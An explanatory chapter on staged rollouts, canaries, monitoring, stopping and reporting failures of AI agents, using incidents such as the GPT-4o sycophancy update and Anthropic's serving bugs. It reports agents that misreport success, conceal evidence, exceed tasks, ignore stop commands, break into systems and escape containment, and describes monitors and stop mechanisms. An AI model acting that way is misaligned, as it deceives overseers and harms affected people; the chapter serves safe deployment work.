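The defective code had gone through CrowdStrike's staged process in February, but nothing activated the defect then, so staging the code was not enough. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on release methods, reports that new programs and new settings trigger most of the company's incidents, so both need the same caution.

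### The stages of a rollout

Suppose the online shop wants to move its refund agent, which handles 600 requests an hour, to a new model. A staged rollout could go like this:

1. The shop's own staff use the new version for their purchases and report anything odd, however minor.
2. The shop sends 5% of customers' requests to the new version. This group is the canary, named after the birds that miners took underground to detect gas. Each request stays with one version from start to finish.
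3. The shop compares the canary with a control group, the customers whose requests still go to the old version.
4. It applies criteria that it wrote down beforehand, such as a limit on how far the canary's rate of wrong refunds may exceed the control group's.
5. If the canary meets the criteria, the shop widens the release to 25%, then 50%, then everyone, with a wait at each stage.
6. If the canary fails, a program sends all new requests back to the old version. This is the rollback.

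The two groups should run at the same time. If the shop compared this week's refunds with last week's, it might blame the new model for a rise in complaints caused by a late delivery van. Google also warns that problems in a canary are hard to see in overall figures. If a new version receives 5% of requests and fails on 20% of those, the overall failure rate rises by only one percentage point. The shop therefore has to count each version's failures separately.

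Google recommends judging a canary on no more than about a dozen measures, chosen for how closely they reflect problems users would notice. Too many measures or overly strict limits cause false alarms, and engineers may then ignore the canary or turn it off. For an agent, the measures should come from records such as the bank's, because an agent's own reports of success are unreliable.

There is little published evidence on how much harm staged rollouts prevent. In *Canary analysis*, Davidovich and Chamley report that the navigation company Waze estimates that canaries can prevent a quarter of its incidents, including most of those that users would notice. The estimate covers one company's conventional software, and agents may well be harder to judge from a small sample.

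### What can change an agent's behaviour

A company that stages only new program code will miss most of the ways in which an agent can change.

| What changes | Example | Who can stage it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The new version is more willing to act without asking | The agent's operator, while the old model remains available |
| Prompt | An instruction to write less makes the agent's code worse | The operator |
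| Tool | A search tool returns dates in a new format | Whoever maintains the tool |
| Permission | A new role lets the agent delete live systems | The operator, by giving the role to a few copies first |
| Serving software, which runs the model and directs requests to it | Some requests reach servers with the wrong settings | Usually the model's provider |
| Outside service | The bank stops rejecting duplicate payments | Only the service's owner |

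The operator's own canary does not protect against a change at the bank, because the change affects both the canary and the control group. Comparing the two would show no difference even if both had started paying customers twice.

### How rare a defect can a canary reveal?

Suppose the shop's new version sends one refund in 10,000 to the wrong customer. The chance that this happens at least once in n canary tasks is

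1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

A defect that affects one task in 10,000 has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 10,000 tasks and a 95% chance in 30,000, by the same arithmetic as the 3/n rule for clean tests. The canary receives 5% of the shop's requests, or 30 an hour, so it needs almost six weeks to handle 30,000. The whole shop would handle that many in about two days.

A small canary is slow to find rare defects. If a defect strikes on average once per 10,000 tasks, the canary takes two weeks to handle that many tasks, while a full release takes a day. The canary reduces harm only after the first error, while the shop notices it and rolls back. If the new version gets the currency wrong on every refund and the shop needs an hour to react, the canary limits the damage to 30 customers instead of 600.

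These percentages also assume that somebody recognises the error. If the shop recognises only one wrong refund in ten, the chance of finding the defect in 30,000 tasks falls from 95% to 26%. The shop would need 300,000 tasks to bring the chance back to 95%.

A new defect is even harder to recognize if the shop only counts failures. If the old version gets one refund in 1,000 wrong, the shop expects about 30 wrong refunds in 30,000 tasks from the old version and 33 from the new one. Chance often moves such a count by five or six. The shop would need more than half a million canary tasks to tell the two versions apart by their counts. A person who reads the individual errors may recognize the defect from a single payment to the wrong customer, if the old version never made that error.

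### How long to wait

Each stage has to last long enough for harm to become visible. Google notes that performance problems typically appear only under heavy load, so a canary that runs overnight can miss them. A customer may not notice a missing refund until the monthly bank statement arrives. The blogger paddo (2026) argues in *The Rollback Is the Product* that trying out a prompt or model on 5% of users for six hours reveals nothing if the complaints come three weeks later.

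Checks between stages can miss a defect that takes even a short time to appear. Azure Front Door, a Microsoft service that directs visitors to its customers' websites, released customers' settings in stages and checked its servers' health at each one. On 29 October 2025 some incompatible settings passed every check. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), in *Azure Front Door*, explain that the servers loaded the settings without trouble and crashed only later, while clearing old data. By then the settings had reached the whole world and replaced the "last known good" copy that Microsoft kept for rollback. A central program on each server then had to reload hundreds of thousands of settings, which took about four and a half hours.

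Microsoft changed the servers so that they finish all this work before they report success, and any such crash should now show within ten seconds. It also slowed the release of customers' settings, which now takes about 45 minutes instead of 5 to 10. Tiwari and colleagues describe another safeguard, then planned, called Food Taster. It is a separate process on each server that loads new settings first and serves no customers, so a crash there does no harm.

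Waiting also creates a temptation to keep checking until a result looks good. Suppose the new version is worse than the old one but has a 5% chance of looking as good on any one day. If the shop checks each day's results separately and widens the release after the first good day, it has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of widening the release within 20 days. Pooling all the results so far reduces this error but does not remove it.

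The shop should therefore decide in advance how many tasks the canary must complete, and widen the release only after it has completed them. The shop can still stop early if the results look bad. Frequent checks for bad results will cause some false alarms, but a false alarm usually only delays the release.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI reported that it had to withdraw an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, even though the update had passed a trial with users. The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

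OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One change rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company chose to trust the users' response over the testers' impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

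The trial was poorly suited to finding this defect because it measured, among other things, how often users gave a thumbs-up, and the update had been partly trained on the same signal. A model that has learned to win approval will probably score well on a measure of approval. Adding more canary users would have made the result more precise but would not have fixed this problem.

OpenAI began the wider rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday it had recognised the problem, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. The rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults. A slower release would have exposed fewer people if OpenAI had treated their complaints as a reason to stop.

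OpenAI promised to let problems such as deception and unreliability block a launch even when other measures look good. In September 2026 it cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the model had become worse at being honest about what it had done and at asking permission before pushing ahead with tasks. Stopping it before any canary was sensible, since a canary is hard to judge when the agent misreports its own actions.

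### Anthropic's serving bugs, August and September 2025

A model's output can also get worse without anyone changing the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping bugs in the software that serves Claude.

On 5 August 2025 a routing error began sending 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the error far more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of the model's requests went to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users had persistent trouble while others had none. About 30% of Claude Code's users had at least one message misrouted.

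On 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers began putting stray Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and obvious errors into code. The third bug came from an attempted repair, in which Anthropic rewrote part of the code that picks each next word and removed a workaround it no longer thought necessary. The workaround had been hiding a compiler bug, which now sometimes made the software discard the most likely word. The failure depended on factors such as how many requests the system processed together and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

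Anthropic used canary groups, standard tests and spot checks. Its tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and partly because the results were too noisy. If a bug affects 0.8% of requests and lowers the success rate on those by ten percentage points, the overall success rate falls by only 0.08 points, which few tests can distinguish from chance. Comparing results server by server would probably have exposed the routing error sooner, because the bad answers came from particular machines.

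The bugs also made one another harder to find, because each caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, which made users' reports seem contradictory. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, a month after the error began, and rolled back the other two changes between 2 and 12 September. It now also runs quality tests continuously on the live system, where a change in the distribution of requests can show up.

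### Later cases

Anthropic had similar trouble with Claude Code in spring 2026. Its postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, describes a third fault in addition to the two already covered (memory loss in sessions and the instruction to write less). On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning because long pauses made the program look frozen. It restored the old default on 7 April after users complained that the agent seemed less intelligent.

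The bug that made the agent forgetful passed code reviews, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's own staff. It affected only sessions idle for more than an hour, and two unrelated experiments inside the company made it harder to reproduce. The instruction to write less passed weeks of internal testing, but one test in a broader set later showed a 3% drop. Anthropic promised gradual rollouts with longer waits for changes that might make the agent less capable. It also said that more of its staff would use exactly the version that customers get, which would make internal use a better test.

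### Defects that staging can miss

The first users to receive a change often differ from the rest. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, explained in May 2026 that it releases changes to one of its main systems to customers on its free plan first. This protects the customers with the most to lose, but some defects may appear only in features that free customers don't use. Similarly, if the shop's canary included only domestic customers, it could not reveal an error in converting currencies. A random sample is more representative, but it puts some of the most important customers at risk from the start.

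Staging also doesn't protect against defects that appear only on certain dates. An agent that miscalculates refund deadlines on 29 February will show no problem at any stage of an October rollout, then fail for all users on the same day. Developers have to test such dates deliberately, for example by changing the clock in a simulation.

Some defects cause failures only at scale. If a new version sends the bank three times as many queries as the old one, a 5% canary raises the total by only 10%, which the bank's system may handle easily. At full release the total triples. An incident of this kind at Microsoft ended on 1 October 2026. Microsoft's *Azure status history* reports that a gradual update of its network equipment resumed in several regions and sent so many requests to the services managing that equipment that they became unreliable.

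Rollback restores the old version of the program but doesn't undo what the new one has already done, such as paying refunds or sending e-mails. The shop should record which version carried out each action so that it can find the affected customers afterwards. As paddo points out, the old version may also no longer work if it needs a database column that the new one has deleted. It is safer to add the new column first and keep the old one until nobody expects to go back. The old version can also contain the more dangerous defect, as Knight Capital's did in 2012.

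### Urgent repairs

A slow rollout also delays improvements. If the change repairs a security flaw, the delay can be dangerous, because attackers can study the repair, find the flaw, and attack machines that have not yet been repaired. CISA, FBI and ACSC's *Safe Software Deployment* (2024), a guide from American and Australian government agencies, therefore advises companies to consider releasing urgent security repairs at a different speed from routine changes. It also recommends an emergency stop that can halt any rollout.

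The shop can compare the cost of releasing a repair in stages with the cost of releasing it to everyone at once. Suppose a defect in its agent wastes $100 a day and a staged release of the repair would take three days. The delay would cost up to $300. Suppose also that the repair has a 1% chance of containing a worse defect, which would cost $300,000 at full release but $15,000 in a 5% canary. Releasing the repair to everyone at once would then add an expected $2,850, so the shop should release it in stages.

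If the existing defect costs $30,000 an hour, the shop can't afford to leave the agent running during a staged repair, but it can switch the agent off and have staff pay refunds while it tests the repair. A fast release makes most sense when neither the old version nor a pause is safe, as when attackers are already using a flaw in a hospital's computers. A driverless taxi company is less often in this position, because it can keep its cars off certain roads until a recall repair is ready.

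An urgent repair can also lead engineers to make related changes without releasing them in stages. On 5 December 2025 Cloudflare was gradually releasing protection against a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. An internal testing tool could not handle the change, so engineers turned the tool off. Cloudflare (2025) explains that they made this second change through a system that sends settings to every server within seconds. The change triggered a coding error that had gone unnoticed for years, and for about 25 minutes it affected websites accounting for some 28% of the company's web traffic. The engineers had followed the standard procedure for an emergency switch, but nobody had used the switch on that kind of rule before.

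By May 2026 Cloudflare had built a system that releases most settings gradually, checks the network's health and reverses bad changes automatically. During that work, a change meant to replace a risky manual task with a safer automated one caused an outage on 20 February 2026, according to Cloudflare (2026).

Even an urgent repair can usually go through a brief canary. Automatic alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident three minutes after the December change, and CrowdStrike's faulty file also crashed machines quickly. Releasing each change to a small group for ten minutes first would probably have prevented most of the harm. A canary that short cannot reveal a rare or delayed defect, so the company should continue to compare results after the repair has gone out.

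## Monitoring, stopping and reporting failures

A rare or delayed defect can get through every stage of a rollout, so a company has to keep watching its agent after release. When something goes wrong, the company has to stop the agent without causing new damage, find out what happened and tell the people affected.

### What to record

A useful record of the deletion in the online shop would contain the following.

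| What to record | Entry for the shop |
|---|---|
| Instruction | The employee's exact words: empty the customer table in the test database |
| Versions | The model, prompt, harness and settings file in use at that moment |
| Tool call | Delete every row, with the address that the harness filled in and the other tools the model could have used |
| Permission used | The account whose password opened the database, but not the password itself |
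| Reported result | Success |
| Outside state | Live table: 40,000 rows before, 0 after. Test table: 500 rows before, 500 after |

Only the last entry makes the mistake obvious. The success message does not help, because the database would have sent the same message if the agent had used the right table. A separate program should count the rows, using its own read-only password, and should not take the addresses from the settings file. If it did, it would look at the live table, find it empty and wrongly confirm that the agent had done its job.

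An agent's own report is weaker evidence of what happened than the state of the outside system, because the agent can repeat a misleading message or claim to have done something it didn't do. For example, counting the payments at the bank would expose duplicates like those that the agents in Li's experiment usually reported as successes.

Checking the state of an outside system is harder when somebody else owns it. A bank, for example, may take a day to show a payment, or may show only part of what changed. The final state can also be correct even though the agent used another person's password to reach it, so the record has to include which permissions the agent used.

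The shop should store these records where the agent cannot change them. METR advised in October 2026 that companies treat monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems have started to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. The customer data in the records is a reason to delete them eventually, but a company that deletes them after a week cannot investigate a failure it notices after a month. Old records can also reveal failures that triggered no alarm, as they did when Anthropic searched past runs for break-ins.

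### Alarms

People can't read every record, so they need alarms. Alarms on the error rate and on spending catch different defects, just as the refund agent's two kinds of limit do. A volume alarm compares the number of actions with the usual number for that hour, and would have gone off within seconds of the start of Knight Capital's flood of orders. The shop's deletion was a single cheap command that succeeded, so an alarm on unusual targets, such as a database the agent has never changed before, is the most likely to catch it.

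Another program should raise an alarm when the records stop arriving, as the frozen alarm program in the 2003 blackout showed.

Lowering an alarm's threshold catches more failures but also causes more false alarms. Suppose the shop's agents take 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 are wrong. Checking an alert takes an employee three minutes and costs $1.50.

| | Sensitive alarm | Strict alarm |
|---|---|---|
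| Wrong actions caught | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Correct actions flagged | 2%, or about 200 | 0.1%, or about 10 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 4% | 33% |
| Time spent on checks | 10.5 hours | 45 minutes |
| Daily cost if a missed error costs $50 | About $360 | About $270 |
| Daily cost if a missed error costs $5,000 | About $5,300 | About $25,000 |

The strict alarm is better for small refunds and the sensitive one for large transfers, so the shop should set different thresholds for different actions. The calculation also overstates the value of the sensitive alarm, because it assumes that an employee examines the 200th alert as carefully as the first. Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands more often as a session went on.

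Automated checks can reduce the work of monitoring. OpenAI has one system that reads a model's chain of thought and others that watch its internal activity. They pass anything suspicious to an automated investigator, which can alert a person. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, this takes about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use. That may be reasonable for a laboratory's strongest models, but a shop whose worst possible error is a $50 refund could get most of the benefit from a spending limit.

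A company also has to decide what happens while an alert is unresolved. CPO Magazine reports that at OpenAI, the process must stop unless an investigator identifies the alert as a false positive within a limited time. This rule risks unnecessary stops to avoid missed failures. OpenAI uses a milder rule for some long-running agents, whose monitor pauses the session and lets the user resume it after a false alarm.

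OpenAI tested that monitor by replaying a small set of cases in which a model had previously misbehaved. The monitor caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged all those it missed to be low severity. In one missed case, the model responded to some stuck programs with a command that can end every program its account is allowed to end. The same command could cause an outage on a shared live server, so the severity rating depends as much on where the model ran the command as on the command itself. Replaying known cases also can't show how well the monitor recognises new ones.

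### How to stop an agent

Telling the model to stop is not enough. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta employee who watched an agent called OpenClaw start deleting the e-mails in her inbox. From her phone, she sent it several commands to stop, but it carried on. By the time she reached her computer and ended the program, it had permanently deleted more than 200 messages.

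A stop should therefore work outside the model. For the shop's refund agent, a reasonable order would be:

1. Block new actions in the harness, for all copies of the agent. The circuit breaker described earlier can do this.
2. Cancel the agent's credentials, including any that it created or found. This also stops programs that the agent started and that no longer depend on the harness.
3. Save the records and the current state of the agent's machines, and suspend any automatic clean-up.
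4. List the unfinished work. Discard requests that the agent never sent. For those it sent without getting an answer, ask the bank what happened before doing anything else.
5. Complete or reverse the half-finished tasks under a separate account, because the agent's own credentials no longer work.
6. Restart a few copies first, and only after somebody has corrected the cause or limited what it can do.

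OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, gives similar advice for work that its monitoring has blocked. Developers should not retry the work automatically, but should keep the tool calls and request identifiers and have somebody compare what the agent did with what it was meant to do. The guide also warns that this monitoring runs alongside the agent, so an action may be complete before the monitor finds anything wrong, and that stopping a request doesn't undo earlier actions.

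Stopping an agent suddenly can itself do harm. If the shop's agent stops after charging a customer but before placing the order, the customer has paid for nothing. A hospital's agent that stops halfway through moving appointments to a new calendar may leave some patients in both calendars and some in neither. Developers can reduce this risk by dividing long tasks into steps that each leave the data in a usable state, and by letting an agent finish its current step when the delay is harmless.

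Restarting a paused system can be as dangerous as stopping it. OpenAI describes an outage that began after a circuit breaker had paused some of the software that assigns computers to its models. During the pause, other programs kept queuing changes based on outdated information. When the pause ended, all the changes ran at once and took many of the computers out of service. The disruption lasted about 30 minutes. Whoever ends a pause should first discard or recheck the queued changes.

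Monitoring software can cause outages too. On 11 December 2024, OpenAI introduced new software for collecting measurements from its computers, and all its services became slow or unavailable for more than four hours. New monitoring software therefore needs a staged rollout, like any other change.

### What 35 seconds leaves out

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system for tracking and stopping the models that run on its research computers. According to OpenAI, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job, and also halts it if the system itself fails. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that an earlier stop mechanism had failed in September.

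The 35 seconds begin when somebody, or some program, decides to intervene. The time in which an agent can do harm is longer:

time to notice + time to decide + time to halt + time until outside effects end

A silent failure can go unnoticed for weeks. Halting the model's output stops only the model, so a deletion it has already requested will continue at the cloud provider, and a program it has started on another machine will keep running.

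Even 35 seconds is a long time in some failures. The PocketOS agent's deletion took nine seconds. Knight Capital was losing roughly $170,000 a second, so it would have lost about $6 million before a stop with a 35-second delay took effect, though this is a small fraction of its actual loss. Quick stops are most useful against harm that builds up over many actions. If a single action can do irreversible harm, the company needs to limit or delay it before it takes effect.

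OpenAI's choice to stop everything when the control system fails makes sense for research, since the company can rerun an experiment. It would be much less suitable for a driverless car on a motorway.

### Incident review without blame

After the shop has restored its customers' records, its manager might want to dismiss the colleague who copied the settings file. Doing so would give the next person who makes such a copy a good reason to keep quiet about it.

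In a blameless review, the reviewers assume that people acted sensibly given what they knew at the time. They establish the order of events from the records, then ask why the live database's address could be labelled "test", why the password gave access to that database, and why no check compared the label with the address before the deletion. They name a person responsible for each repair and set a date for it, because a review that ends in general advice rarely changes anything.

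The same approach is useful for models. Investigators who stop at "the model made a mistake" stop as early as those who settle for "the operator made a mistake", and the wrong address in the file goes uncorrected.

Managers can still be held responsible for bad decisions, such as refusing to pay for backups, when a review doesn't assign blame. The review can describe the decision and its consequences, and the company can deal with deliberate or repeated recklessness separately. But if the reviewers report to the manager who made the decision, they may focus on a technical cause instead, such as an error in a settings file. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead or check investigations of the worst AI incidents, with permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

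Aviation has a way to learn from failures before they cause an accident. In 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided a crash, but the warning had not reached other airlines. In 1976 NASA started the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others.

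NASA removes the names before it shares the reports. The FAA, which can punish pilots, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The waiver does not cover accidents or crimes. The system works because NASA, which collects the reports, does not punish pilots, and because reporting can spare a pilot a penalty.

An equivalent for AI agents would be most useful for near misses, such as a deletion that failed only because a password had expired. Companies have little reason to publish these now, and customers never see them.

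### What public collections can show

Several groups collect AI incidents from public sources instead. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) compiled 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and September 2026. They searched 17 kinds of source, such as press reports and security advisories, and required a quotation to support each record.

| How the event became known | Records | With realised harm |
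|---|---|---|
| Failure with no adversary | 92 | 87 |
| Real attack or attempted attack | 110 | 92 |
| Weakness disclosed to the developer | 199 | 2 |
| Researchers' demonstration | 86 | 3 |

The 92 failures that involved no adversary are the closest to ordinary defects. By the registry's counts, nearly half of them involved physical machines rather than agents built on language models.

The 95% in the first row is a share of recorded failures, and harmful failures may be more likely to be recorded than harmless ones. Suppose agents fail 10,000 times and 100 of those failures harm somebody. If the press reports 87 of the harmful failures and 5 of the harmless ones, a collection of those reports will show harm in 95% of its records, although the true share is 1%. The registry also doesn't count the tasks that agents completed without trouble, so their failure rate cannot be calculated from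 it. It counts each event once, regardless of how many people were affected.

Comparisons within the registry can mislead for similar reasons. Among language-model agents that took the action themselves, 54% of records on fully autonomous systems involve harm, compared with only 8% of records on systems that ask for approval. But nearly all the records on systems that ask for approval are disclosed weaknesses and demonstrations, which seldom involve harm. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the figures for the whole registry so that every group had the same mix of records, the share involving harm ranged only from 34% to 45%.

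One person assigned the original labels, and a second person could see those labels while checking them. The researchers disclose as a conflict of interest that their employer sells security products for agents.

The registry is more useful for finding what tests leave out. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a well-known set of 1,054 test cases, and found that every case involves an attacker. A company that relied on InjecAgent would not learn whether its agent might delete the wrong table when no one is attacking it.

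Wang and colleagues studied 695 incidents from two older public databases and asked what the people involved could see, stop or undo. In 152 cases, nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or other people. In 60 cases, somebody could see the failure but had no real chance to prevent its effect, and 54 of these involved highly autonomous systems. In 42 cases, an attempt to stop the system or hand control to a person failed.

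This collection is larger than the registry partly because it defines an agent more broadly. About two thirds of the incidents involved little autonomy, and many concerned chatbots, including some that users became emotionally dependent on. The collection is also incomplete. The researchers checked 280 of the 2,775 records that their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, or a quarter of the total.

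METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a much smaller collection with a different purpose. It covers the 44 deliberate cases mentioned earlier, so it excludes most ordinary defects. Eighteen come from METR's tests, 24 from public documents and two from companies that reported them anonymously. In 25 cases the agent both exceeded its task and tried to conceal something. None of the agents disabled a monitor or erased its logs effectively. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44, but acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld much worse cases.

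Adding the three totals would make no sense, because they count different things and some events, such as Replit's deletion, appear in more than one collection. All three collections depend on what somebody chose to publish. Wang and colleagues also found that the two databases leave out facts an engineer would want, such as how many actions the agent took after the last human input and whether anyone could undo the result. A common reporting form with those fields would make future collections more useful, even if they still could not give a failure rate.

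### Who must be told, and when

The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 both require companies to report some incidents to the authorities.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | What counts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system to the national authority | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
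| AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to the EU's AI Office | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days |
| SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model to California's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

"High-risk" in Article 73 refers to listed uses, such as hiring or running critical infrastructure, and to AI in some regulated products. The rules were due to apply from August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for the products, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 73 would then have little practical effect before December 2027. Article 55 has applied since August 2025 and covers models with systemic risk, which is presumed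 when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Critical safety incidents include a loss of control over a model that causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it happens outside a test and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It allows fines of up to $1 million per violation for the largest developers. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of the first violation, over the release of a programming model. OpenAI denied violating the law.

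Most of the failures described so far would not meet these thresholds. The shop's agent is not a high-risk system, the deletion it carried out injured nobody, and the shop did not develop the model. Anthropic's models broke into real organisations but caused no bodily injury. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with both laws, also addresses catastrophic and systemic risks.

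The bigger gap is in notifying the people harmed. Under these AI laws, the report goes to an authority, and neither law has a general rule that the company must also tell the owner of a system its agent has damaged. European data protection law fills part of this gap, but only for personal data. If the shop loses customers' personal data, it normally has 72 hours to tell the data protection authority, and it must also tell the customers if the risk to them is high. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that removed a stranger from a waiting list while exploring a booking system and could not restore the person's place. The stranger had no connection with the agent or its user and might never have found out why the place was gone.

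Companies can disclose more than the law requires. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a voluntary reporting process in September 2026, along with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. Such reports help researchers, but an affected organisation needs to hear about a failure much sooner, while it can still change passwords and check its data.

Suppose an agent breaks into a hospital's data portal in June and the hospital learns of it only in September. For those three months, the hospital does not know that it needs to fix the vulnerability the agent used or warn its patients.

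A deadline of 15 days would not necessarily prevent such a delay, because the deadlines in both laws start only when the company knows about the incident. A company with poor monitoring can report long after an incident and still meet them. A better rule would also require companies to keep adequate records and to notify the owner of an affected system as soon as they have good reason to think their agent got in. Early notices will sometimes be wrong, but the owner can check its own logs, and the company can explain the cause later.
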